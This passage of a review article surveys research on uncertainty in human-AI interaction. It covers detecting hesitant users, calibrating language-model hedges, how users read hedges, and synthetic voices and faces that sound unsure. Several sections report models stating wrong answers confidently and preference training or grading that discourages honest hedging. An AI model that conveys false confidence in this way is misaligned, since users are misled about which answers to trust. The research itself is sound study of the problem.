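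Martins and colleagues came third with 0.746 and used no video. Their system divides each recording into overlapping five-second stretches, so that a brief hesitation does not disappear in a long fluent answer. On a separate set of test videos, adding measures of pauses, pitch and loudness to a simpler version lowered its score from 0.705 to 0.636. Also adding measures of hedges and mixed feelings, and the type of question, raised the score to 0.710. Since some questions were meant to provoke hesitation, part of the small gain over the simpler version may come from knowing the type of question.

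Systems also do worse on people they have not been tuned to. *CF-Net* (2026) reports that one system's score fell from 0.830 on the videos used to check it during development to 0.714 on test videos of other people. The drop might be larger in another country, because nearly all the recordings are in English, and Nölle and colleagues found that British and Chinese viewers interpret raised eyebrows differently.

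The competition tested only classification. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio--Text Cross-Attention* (2026) says that a system could "in principle" change how and when it responds to a hesitant user. The physics tutor shows that accurate detection alone would not establish whether such adjustments would help anyone change a habit.

### Faces after a wrong answer from Alexa

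A voice assistant could also use people's reactions to detect its own mistakes. For *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021) filmed 21 people asking Amazon's Alexa questions of their choice. One person asked it to spell "seven" and heard the spelling of "salmon". A researcher labelled each clip by whether Alexa had answered correctly, not by what the user felt.

Online workers then watched silent clips and guessed whether the person had got what they wanted. They were right 52.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 56.5%, since 13 of the 23 clips each worker saw followed correct answers. Sound might have helped, but these silent reactions would be a poor basis for automatic correction.

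Part of the difficulty is labelling users' reactions, because a user can frown at something unrelated to Alexa, or be pleased and then annoyed by the same answer. One German participant was satisfied when Alexa found the right city for a weather report, then dissatisfied when it gave the temperature in Fahrenheit. Reactions were also more consistent within one person than between people.

Cuadra and colleagues noticed that Alexa sounded equally certain whether it was right or wrong, and that this made users slower to realise that something had gone wrong. They did not measure the delay, but the effect is plausible because users had no cue in Alexa's voice to check the answer.

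### Pauses in the middle of a turn

A voice system has to let the user finish before it can respond to a hesitation. This is particularly hard for full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time. Researchers test these models' pause handling, which *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) defines as whether a model stays silent when the user pauses within a turn.

Many models still start talking when a user has paused but not finished. In *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a new system did this during 17% of pauses in artificially constructed recordings, compared with 58% for the next-best open-source system. But two of its rivals, Moshi and PersonaPlex, replied faster when the user had finished.

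It is hard to build a voice system that replies quickly and also waits through a speaker's pauses. In *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a model with extra training on recorded conversations replied faster than the version without it, but handled pauses worse. Moshi and PersonaPlex, which learned from similar conversations, were also more likely to treat a pause as the end of a turn. Hesitant speakers are the most likely to lose their turn as a result.

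Developers can teach models to wait while a user thinks. *CharDuplex* (2026) inserts pauses into training dialogues at points where a user might be remembering, calculating or deciding. But a model that waits can still miss the user's uncertainty. If a user says "Book the train for, um, Tuesday?", the model might stay silent during the "um" and then book Tuesday, whereas a travel agent would probably ask whether Tuesday was right.

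Older telephone systems often asked such questions too, but to have the caller confirm words the system might have misrecognised. According to *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), current audio agents have largely abandoned this practice. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) says that tests have concentrated on when models speak, and treats whether the reply gives the help needed as a separate question. These comparisons cover research systems and open models, so commercial assistants may behave differently.

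### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as features of the face or voice. It bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires organisations to inform the people they use it on.

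The Act's introductory text lists embarrassment and shame as examples of emotions, but not uncertainty or hesitation. The ban would therefore clearly cover a school that used cameras to detect embarrassed pupils. Detecting doubt is a harder case, because a pupil can be unsure of an answer without feeling any emotion about it. But developers often describe their work in emotional terms. Litman and Forbes-Riley call uncertainty an "affective state", a term they use for both emotions and attitudes. González-González and colleagues call ambivalence and hesitancy "subtle and conflicting emotions".

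A European school that used a tutor like ITSPOKE would therefore take a legal risk, because the tutor infers doubt partly from the voice. A tutor that looked only for hedges in typed answers would fall outside these rules because it would use no biometric data. An online health programme that detected hesitancy from video would normally fall outside the ban, which covers only work and education. It could still count as emotion recognition, since the Act's definition includes intentions and the programme would try to infer whether someone intends to change.

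## Matching a language model's hedges to its chance of being wrong

A system that detects doubt in its users may still express none in its own answers. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them for details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had accompanied a wrong answer, almost nine in ten wrong answers would have carried no warning.

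Chatbots run on language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A truthful hedge depends on an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, a rule for turning that estimate into words, and a reader who interprets those words as intended. Even with a good estimate, the model can still write "certainly" when the answer is doubtful, or the user can overlook an appropriate "probably".

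### Estimating the chance of an error

The estimate that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model already produces as it writes. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low because they contain more tokens, so researchers often average over the length. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes the harder problem that many wordings can express one meaning. If a model divides its probability between "Fiep Westendorp" and "It was Fiep Westendorp", each wording looks doubtful although both give the same answer.

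Another method is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, the answers can differ. A second program groups answers that imply each other, and the researcher calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. In its simplest form, this is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

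where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If eight of ten answers name Fiep Westendorp and two name Annie M.G. Schmidt, the entropy is 0.50. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The method is expensive. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of ten extra answers at 11 times that of a single one. It also measures only consistency, so a model that has picked up a common mistake may repeat it ten times and look certain.

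Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that when Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju did this in 2023 for models' explanations of their answers, the stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good the explanations were. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to the token "true" as its confidence.

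Finally, a probe is a small program that looks for signs of error in the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a model's internal state could be used to distinguish true statements from false ones. But a probe needs both marked examples and access to the model's internal state, and people who use a commercial model over the internet do not have that access.

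Researchers often compare such estimates using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect estimate scores 1. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The table gives AUC for two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

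| Estimate | Qwen, trivia | Qwen, maths | Qwen, programming | Llama, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Stated percentage | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

No method was best in every case. On the same trivia questions, P(True) worked very well for Qwen but hardly better than chance for Llama, for which agreement among repeated answers worked best. Ou and colleagues found that methods in which a model assesses its own answer worked better in larger models, so these figures probably understate what the best current models could do. The maths scores also come from a harsh test, in which the models couldn't write out any working and were seldom right. The two methods with the best average across all of Ou and colleagues' measures were both based on agreement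 among repeated answers.

Agreement also did well outside plain text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* compared methods across 12 models and found that agreement best predicted errors in long answers about images, while stated percentages were close to chance. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that take sound as input, as a voice assistant does. Semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token probabilities, although the ranking of methods varied more on tests of trustworthiness than on tests of understanding and reasoning.

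### Calibration error

An estimate can separate right answers from wrong ones and still give misleading percentages. The usual measure of this second fault is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap within each band, and weight it by the number of answers in the band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

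Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers.

| Average confidence in the band | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 11 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so this figure doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the top two bands and underconfident in the lowest.

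A model can also have a low calibration error without helping users find its mistakes. The model in the example gets 74 of its 100 answers right. If it attached "74% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which 26 answers to check. P(True) had the opposite problem in Ou and colleagues' results for Qwen on trivia. Its AUC of 0.86 was the highest of the four estimates in the table, but its calibration error was 53 points. Stated percentages had a lower AUC, 0.73, and a lower calibration error, 20 points.

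Developers can repair the second kind of failure more easily than the first. If answers scored at 90% are right only 40% of the time, developers can fit a conversion table to past answers and use it to replace the 90 with a 40. This doesn't help if right and wrong answers receive the same scores.

### Do models' hedges follow their own uncertainty?

Even when a model has a usable estimate of its chance of being wrong, its hedges still have to match that estimate. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether they do, by a lenient standard. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people, for example with answers it gave nine times out of ten, as long as it did so consistently, since a regular user might then learn what the model meant by it.

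The researchers told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge, and repeated this on 11 sets of questions.

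Within one set of questions, the hedges were fairly consistent. The model's average confidence when it used a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan used the averages from one set to predict confidence in another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicated on one kind of question could badly misjudge it on another.

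Different hedges also had very similar averages. Most models kept them in roughly the same order across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the orderings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether one of these models hedges at all is therefore much more informative than whether it says "possibly" or "probably".

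Liu and Cohan retested four models with a prompt telling them that they have good insight into their own uncertainty. All four distinguished less between one hedge and another, although earlier work had shown that this prompt makes models' hedges match people's interpretations better.

### Training models to hedge

A developer can instead train the model to hedge appropriately. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) estimated how uncertain a model was about its answers, added hedges to match, and trained the model on the hedged answers. They chose the hedges from a table of the probability ranges that people had given for each phrase in psycholinguistic research. After this training, the model is supposed to produce fitting hedges without repeated sampling.

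*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a model's answer so that the wording matches a measured confidence, without changing the model itself. This worked better than prompting, but the wording can be no more accurate than the confidence estimate behind it. The most reliable estimate in that study again came from agreement among repeated answers, which requires running the model several times.

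A third approach, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, uses a simulated listener. One model answers a question, and a second model, acting as the listener, accepts or rejects the answer. Training favours wording that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This directly targets the wording's effect on a listener, but a model may not respond to hedges as people do.

These methods differ in their goals. Eikema and colleagues match the hedge to the model's own uncertainty, so by their standard a model that consistently makes the same mistake should state it firmly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use the correct answers in training. Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the model's consistency is useful to them only to the extent that it predicts this.

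Few researchers have worked on making language models hedge as people do. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on how language models express uncertainty. In 61% of the methods the model gave a number, while only 19% had it hedge naturally in the wording of its answer. Prompting accounted for 78% of the methods, even though many studies have found that the percentages models give when prompted are poorly calibrated.

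### Why models sound sure

Part of the reason is how developers train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the language model will learn to leave hedges out, even accurate ones.

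Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024. As Ulmer and colleagues describe it, reward models scored plain statements highest, gave lower scores to statements with phrases such as "I'm certain", and gave negative scores to hedged ones. The pressure is therefore mostly towards plain statements rather than explicit claims of certainty. Plain statements can still mislead, because saying "The train leaves at six" implies that the speaker knows.

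Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference training made models' token probabilities less well calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated. A model may therefore give a reasonable figure when a user asks how confident it is, even if its original answer expressed no doubt.

A model may also sound more certain because of what it has already written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it. They compare this to people who rate an option more highly after choosing it. They did not test this conjecture.

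Grading, like preference training, can discourage a model from expressing uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Some graders also penalise hedges directly. In a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise social blunders, Strachan and colleagues gave no credit for answers that considered the right explanation without committing to it. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* that counting those answers improved the score only slightly.

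Holl-Etten and colleagues scored hedging separately from accuracy in a similar test with data from November 2023. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy but hedged in up to 42% of its answers. The researchers regard this as a drawback in a tool for autistic users, who benefit most from clear answers. But some questions asked for a guess, such as "How do you think Helen felt?", about a woman who has just heard about her own surprise party. A person would probably say "probably disappointed" too, since nobody in the story says how Helen feels, so frequent hedging is not necessarily a fault.

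### Relationship and stakes

Ulmer and colleagues point out that human hedges also depend on the listener's status and on the stakes, as in Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness. Language models learn from text full of such hedges, so their own hedges may follow the same social patterns.

Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations. The models played roles such as an employee trying to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

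The models' calibration also changed drastically, with errors of up to 44 percentage points. In some settings, phrases of certainty accompanied right answers and hedges accompanied wrong ones, while in others the pattern was reversed. The questions had not become harder, so most of the change must have come from how the models expressed themselves.

Some of it was presumably good acting, because a suspect who wants to dispel suspicion has reason to sound sure. But it would be a problem if an ordinary user's tone had similar effects. Ulmer and colleagues cite work by Sicilia and colleagues in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's. A model might therefore express different degrees of confidence in the same fact to a nervous user and a brisk one.

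Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate human hedging more closely, an aim they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They want models to use each expression consistently, to adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance of risk, and to explain why they are unsure. Consistency and adaptation can conflict, because a "probably" tailored to each user no longer means the same thing to everyone.

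One way to reconcile them is to keep the meaning of the words fixed and mention a doubt only when the stakes are high enough. A 5% chance of error hardly matters in an answer about a film's release date, but a user asking about the dose of a medicine would want to know about it. It is harder to justify a model hedging facts out of politeness. If it says "I think" to spare a user's feelings, the user has one more reason to discount the phrase when the answer is doubtful.

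### How users read the hedges

People respond to the strength of a hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people trivia answers introduced by different phrases. The table shows how often people relied on the answer after each phrase.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
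| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each may rest on as few as 25 responses, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. The overall trend is large enough to hold even with samples that small. Most people will disregard an answer if the model begins with "I'm not sure", which is a loss if the answer is usually right.

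Steyvers and colleagues measured how well models convey their confidence to users. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers with the explanations that models produced by default, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants did not see the models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities or P(True). The table shows how well the participants' judgments and the models' confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones, again measured by AUC.

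| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Users' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The users did only slightly better than guessing, although there was an estimate that would have helped them. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, but that result partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so people who expected normal performance were bound to look too trusting. All three models are also several generations old.

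In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident when the wording was surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, though no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a few extra sentences can partly offset a hedge.

The researchers had assigned the wordings without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of truthful hedges, they kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer. In these cases, users' judgements were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. This is the most direct evidence that selective hedging works, but the researchers picked out the matching cases after the experiment, and no participant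 used an assistant whose hedges were reliable throughout.

Although participants judged the model's answers more accurately, their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most knew too little about the subjects to do better. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look it up or ask somebody else.

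In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them look things up. Three groups saw replies from an invented AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the replies contained a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI system.

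People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance. A reader may take "there is uncertainty" as a remark about the state of medicine, but "I'm not sure" as a warning about the particular reply.

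Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedged reply was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. The hedges still helped because the system was wrong half the time, and at that error rate almost anything that made people more careful was an improvement. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct replies. The experiment shows that people act on hedges, but not how much they would gain from accurate ones.

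A large experiment from May 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of marking uncertainty within an answer. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because the unmarked words looked safer by comparison, but didn't make them better at noticing its errors. Marking the whole answer or the relations it asserted made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw marked relations also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, seemingly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

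Where a hedge appears matters more in a long answer, because a reader who sees "I'm not entirely sure" at the top of six paragraphs cannot tell which one to doubt. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a system that helps users find the uncertain parts of a long answer, judge them and decide what to do.

### Constant and selective hedging

A common objection to hedging by machines is that users will learn to ignore it, as they ignore a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. If a chatbot hedges every answer, users are right to ignore the hedges, because a hedge, like an "um", is informative only if it is more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

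Selective hedging can meet that condition and still disappoint users. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and hedges 20, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find most of the errors, but 13 of the 20 answers they check will be right. If they expect "I'm not sure" to mean "probably wrong", they may conclude too early that the hedges are worthless.

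The experiments were too short to show how soon that happens. Kim and colleagues' participants answered eight questions and Steyvers and colleagues' answered 40, while people may use a chatbot every day for months. To test the objection, researchers would have to follow regular users of two assistants that hedge equally often, one at random and one when an error is likely, and see whether people still respond to the second assistant's hedges after they have stopped responding to the first's.

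### What developers ask of their models

Two of the largest developers have published rules on the subject. One is Anthropic, whose January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and acknowledge when it does not know something. The constitution also lists needless caveats as a failing of overcautious assistants. In effect, it asks Claude to hedge selectively, but it does not specify how likely an error must be before Claude should mention the possibility.

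The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also recommended expressing uncertainty in ordinary language rather than percentages unless the user asks for a number, and hedging when the doubt should affect what the user does.

A model will keep hedging after training only if confident errors are penalized heavily enough, so ranking the five outcomes does not settle when it should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the chance of being right is p, a confident answer scores 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1, which is half as much. A model trained on these scores should answer confidently whenever p is above 50% and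 otherwise say nothing, so it would never hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer scores 6p − 4 on average, and hedging becomes the best choice when p is between 50% and 75%.

Neither document shows how its developer's models behave. In the independent tests, the hedges of OpenAI's GPT-5 matched its own confidence fairly well within one kind of question but poorly across different kinds. Liu and Cohan did not test a Claude model. Ulmer and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is older than the constitution, so their results cannot show whether the rules have had any effect.

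## Synthetic voices and faces that express doubt

A chatbot that speaks its answers can express doubt through its voice as well as its words. Many voice assistants write an answer and then convert the text to speech. If the text is only "Fiep Westendorp", these assistants pronounce the name the same way whether the answer has a 55% or a 99% chance of being right. To make the difference audible, a developer needs a method of adding hesitation to synthetic speech and a rule for which answers should get it. Researchers have worked on the method since the early 2000s, but have done much less work on the rule.

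### Three ways to make a voice hesitate

The most direct way to make a synthetic voice sound uncertain is to specify each cue by hand. A developer can make the voice wait four seconds, say "uh", or end a word on a higher pitch. Wollermann and Lasarcyk (2007), in *Modeling and Perceiving of (Un)Certainty in Articulatory Speech Synthesis*, varied pitch and delay, and listeners recognised which answers were meant to sound certain. They used an articulatory synthesiser, which calculates sound from a model of the throat, mouth and vocal folds. This lets researchers change the pitch of a word without changing the rest of it, which is harder with most modern voices. However, someone has to adjust the modelled movements for every word.

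Rules also have to cover the words around a hesitation. A program that inserts "uh" after "the" should pronounce "the" as "thee" instead of "thuh". *Interactive Hesitation Synthesis* lists "thee" as the English form before a hesitation.

A second way is to write the hesitation into the text, as an "uh" or a tag for a laugh, and have the voice speak or perform it. Language models rarely write this way unless told to, because developers train them to produce clean prose. LiveKit's *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*, a guide for developers, advises giving the model very explicit instructions, since telling it to "be conversational" is not enough.

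The third way is to train the voice on recorded conversation. The blog post *AI Spontaneities?* shows why transcripts are a poor substitute. It discusses a project to recreate old arguments before the US Supreme Court, which made no tape recordings before 1955. Actors read the transcripts, and software altered their voices. But the transcripts left out the fillers, false starts and laughs, and even a skilled actor will not put most of them back. A synthetic voice trained only on people reading aloud also lacks most of these features.

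Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, combined the last two methods. They trained their program first on read speech and then on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish man, each about ten minutes long. A researcher can type "uh" anywhere in a sentence and set the average pitch and speed. The program generates intonation that fits how the man spoke, so the result sounds less artificial than an edited recording.

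### How the cues combine

In several experiments on synthetic doubt, a person asks a robot a question and the robot gives a one-word answer. Lasarcyk, Wollermann and colleagues (2013), in *On the modelling of prosodic cues in synthetic speech*, varied whether the answer ended on a rising or falling pitch and whether a filler came before it. Listeners heard more doubt when the answer had both a rising pitch and a filler than when it had only one of them, and neither cue was reliably stronger. In a companion experiment, *Disfluencies and uncertainty perception* (2013), rising pitch conveyed more doubt than a pause did.

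Bellinghausen and colleagues give the most detailed figures, from an experiment comparing autistic and non-autistic listeners. A research assistant appeared to show pictures of fruit and vegetables to a robot and asked in German, "What do you see?" The robot answered with a word such as "bananas". In the confident version, it replied after one second and its pitch fell. In other versions, the researchers lengthened the delay to four seconds, added "äh" (the German "uh"), made the pitch rise at the end, or combined these cues. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain).

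| Cues in the answer | Autistic listeners | Non-autistic listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.21 | 4.14 |
| Moderate rise | 3.50 | 3.18 |
| Pause | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| Strong rise | 3.07 | 2.39 |
| "Äh" | 2.75 | 2.21 |
| "Äh" and pause | 2.32 | 1.96 |
| Pause and strong rise | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| "Äh" and strong rise | 2.07 | 1.75 |
| All three | 1.68 | 1.50 |

The first cue made the largest difference. Across both groups, "äh" alone lowered the average from 4.18 to 2.48. Adding a third cue to any pair lowered it by about half a point at most, a drop that could be due to chance. The scale stops at 1, so it may hide some of the third cue's effect. A developer could probably use these cues to express two or three levels of doubt, but not a precise percentage.

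The autistic listeners took longer over many of their ratings. For "äh" with a strong rise, they averaged 4.7 seconds and the others 2.6, although this difference was no longer significant after Bellinghausen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Each person heard each version only once, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the groups. There is no sign in these figures that autistic users would need different cues.

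The effects of the cues do not always simply add together. Bellinghausen and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment in which Székely and colleagues used a neural network to produce conversational speech. Listeners heard more doubt when the voice spoke with less effort, used fillers, or drew out small grammatical words. But the cues interacted, particularly the fillers and the drawn-out words, so a developer who wants a particular level of doubt has to test the whole combination on listeners.

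### Where to put the "uh"

A filler expresses more doubt in the middle of a sentence than at the start. Kirkland and colleagues tested this with eight sentences, all beginning with "I think". In "I think that's the more accurate version", for example, they added "uh" either at the beginning or just before "accurate". They produced each version at three pitches and three speeds, and 34 people rated the 216 recordings on a scale from very hesitant to very confident.

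Listeners rated sentences without a filler as the most confident and those with a filler in the middle as the least. Lower pitch and faster speech also made the voice sound more confident. The filler had the largest effect of the three, but the changes in pitch and speed were moderate. The average speed, for example, ranged from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second. Kirkland and colleagues suggest using fillers to change apparent doubt a lot, and pitch and speed to change it a little.

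The result for average pitch needs some caution. When Goupil and Aucouturier recorded people who were really unsure, pitch moved differently within the word, but its average did not differ. Kirkland and colleagues did not control the melody at the end of each sentence, so their program may sometimes have raised the average by adding a final rise, and listeners could have been responding to that rise.

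The position of a drawn-out sound can also show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *The greennn tree* (2019), Betz and colleagues had a synthetic voice give instructions such as "search for the green tree" and lengthened either the first or the last sound of the colour word. People mostly took a long first sound to mean doubt about the colour and a long last sound to mean doubt about the object. A voice assistant could use this when it is sure of the day of a train but not of the time. It would need to estimate separately how certain it was of each fact, and if it put the cue in the wrong place, the user would check the wrong one.

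### Do such voices sound less natural?

Becker and colleagues claim that cues of uncertainty do not make a synthetic voice sound less natural. Most of the evidence supports this. Lasarcyk and colleagues found no significant correlation between how uncertain and how natural the answers sounded. Earlier studies that added fillers to voices assembled from recorded fragments also found no reliable loss of naturalness.

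Ratings by autistic and non-autistic listeners suggest that the claim is a little too strong. On a scale from 1 to 5, naturalness averaged 3.41 for the confident answers and 2.95 for those with a pause and a strong rise, the lowest of any version. The overall effect of the cues narrowly missed significance, but the difference between these two versions was significant. Individual listeners also tended to rate answers as more natural when they thought them more certain, with an average correlation of about 0.44 for non-autistic listeners and 0.21 for autistic ones.

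Any loss of naturalness therefore seems small, though the voice already sounded somewhat artificial and so had less naturalness to lose. The answers were also single words from a robot looking at fruit, and people may react differently to a four-second silence on a bank's telephone line.

Researchers, including Wester and colleagues in 2015, have also added fillers to synthetic voices to change the personality people hear in them. If the same "uh" can suggest both doubt about an answer and a trait of the speaker, a user may mistake one for the other. Someone who decides that an assistant is hesitant by nature has a reason to ignore its hesitations, as listeners did with the speaker who supposedly had trouble recognising objects.

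### Faces that look unsure

An animated face gives a developer more ways to show doubt, including doubt about what the user said. In 2002, researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, tested this with a talking head that played a travel agent. A recorded customer asked in Swedish to travel from Stockholm to Linköping, and the head replied "Linköping". Seventeen viewers judged whether the head had understood and accepted the request or was uncertain about it, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5.

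The researchers gave each of six features two settings and showed all 64 combinations. They combined the judgements and confidence ratings into a score from −5, for a head that clearly seemed uncertain, to +5, for one that clearly seemed to accept the request. The last column shows how much the average score rose when the feature changed from the doubtful setting to the accepting one.

| Feature | Accepting setting | Doubtful setting | Difference |
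|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Smile | Neutral | 2.52 |
| Pitch | Like a statement | Like a question | 1.58 |
| Eyebrows | Raised | Frowning | 1.28 |
| Head | Nod | Leaning back | 0.92 |
| Eyes | Slightly narrowed | Wide open | 0.59 |
| Delay | Almost none | One second longer | 0.18 |

The differences for the eyes and the delay could be due to chance. The eyebrow result agrees with the later finding by Nölle and colleagues that frowns look doubtful and raised brows often look confident.

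The smile had the strongest effect, although smiles were a poor guide to certainty in the quiz experiments. The travel agent was only repeating a destination, so viewers had little reason to see shame in the smile and could take it as a friendly sign of acceptance. The same smile might not reassure users when the agent answers a factual question.

For *Understanding RUTH*, researchers recorded the signals people use when unsure and reproduced them on an animated face called RUTH. Viewers could tell different levels of uncertainty apart in the animations as well as in videos of people.

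Users may also prefer seeing doubt to hearing it stated. Marsi and van Rooden (2007), in *Expressing Uncertainty with a Talking Head in a Multimodal Question-Answering System*, argued for showing uncertainty in the face and voice, and cited unpublished work in which users preferred visual signals. But people may prefer a raised eyebrow to "I'm not sure" because it bothers them less, and that preference is not a good reason to use the eyebrow if they also miss it more often.

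### Showing what the system is unsure about

When a system is unsure, the user needs to know the source of the uncertainty in order to help. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction*, by Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system from 2014 that tries to show both that it is unsure and why. The system is an animated head outside an office that greets visitors, takes messages and arranges meetings with the office's owner. It has to work out who is present, whether they want to talk to it, whose turn it is to speak, what they said and what they want. A mistake about any of these can cause mistakes about the others.

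For each thing that the system needs to know, it stores three items:

u = (X, H(X), U)

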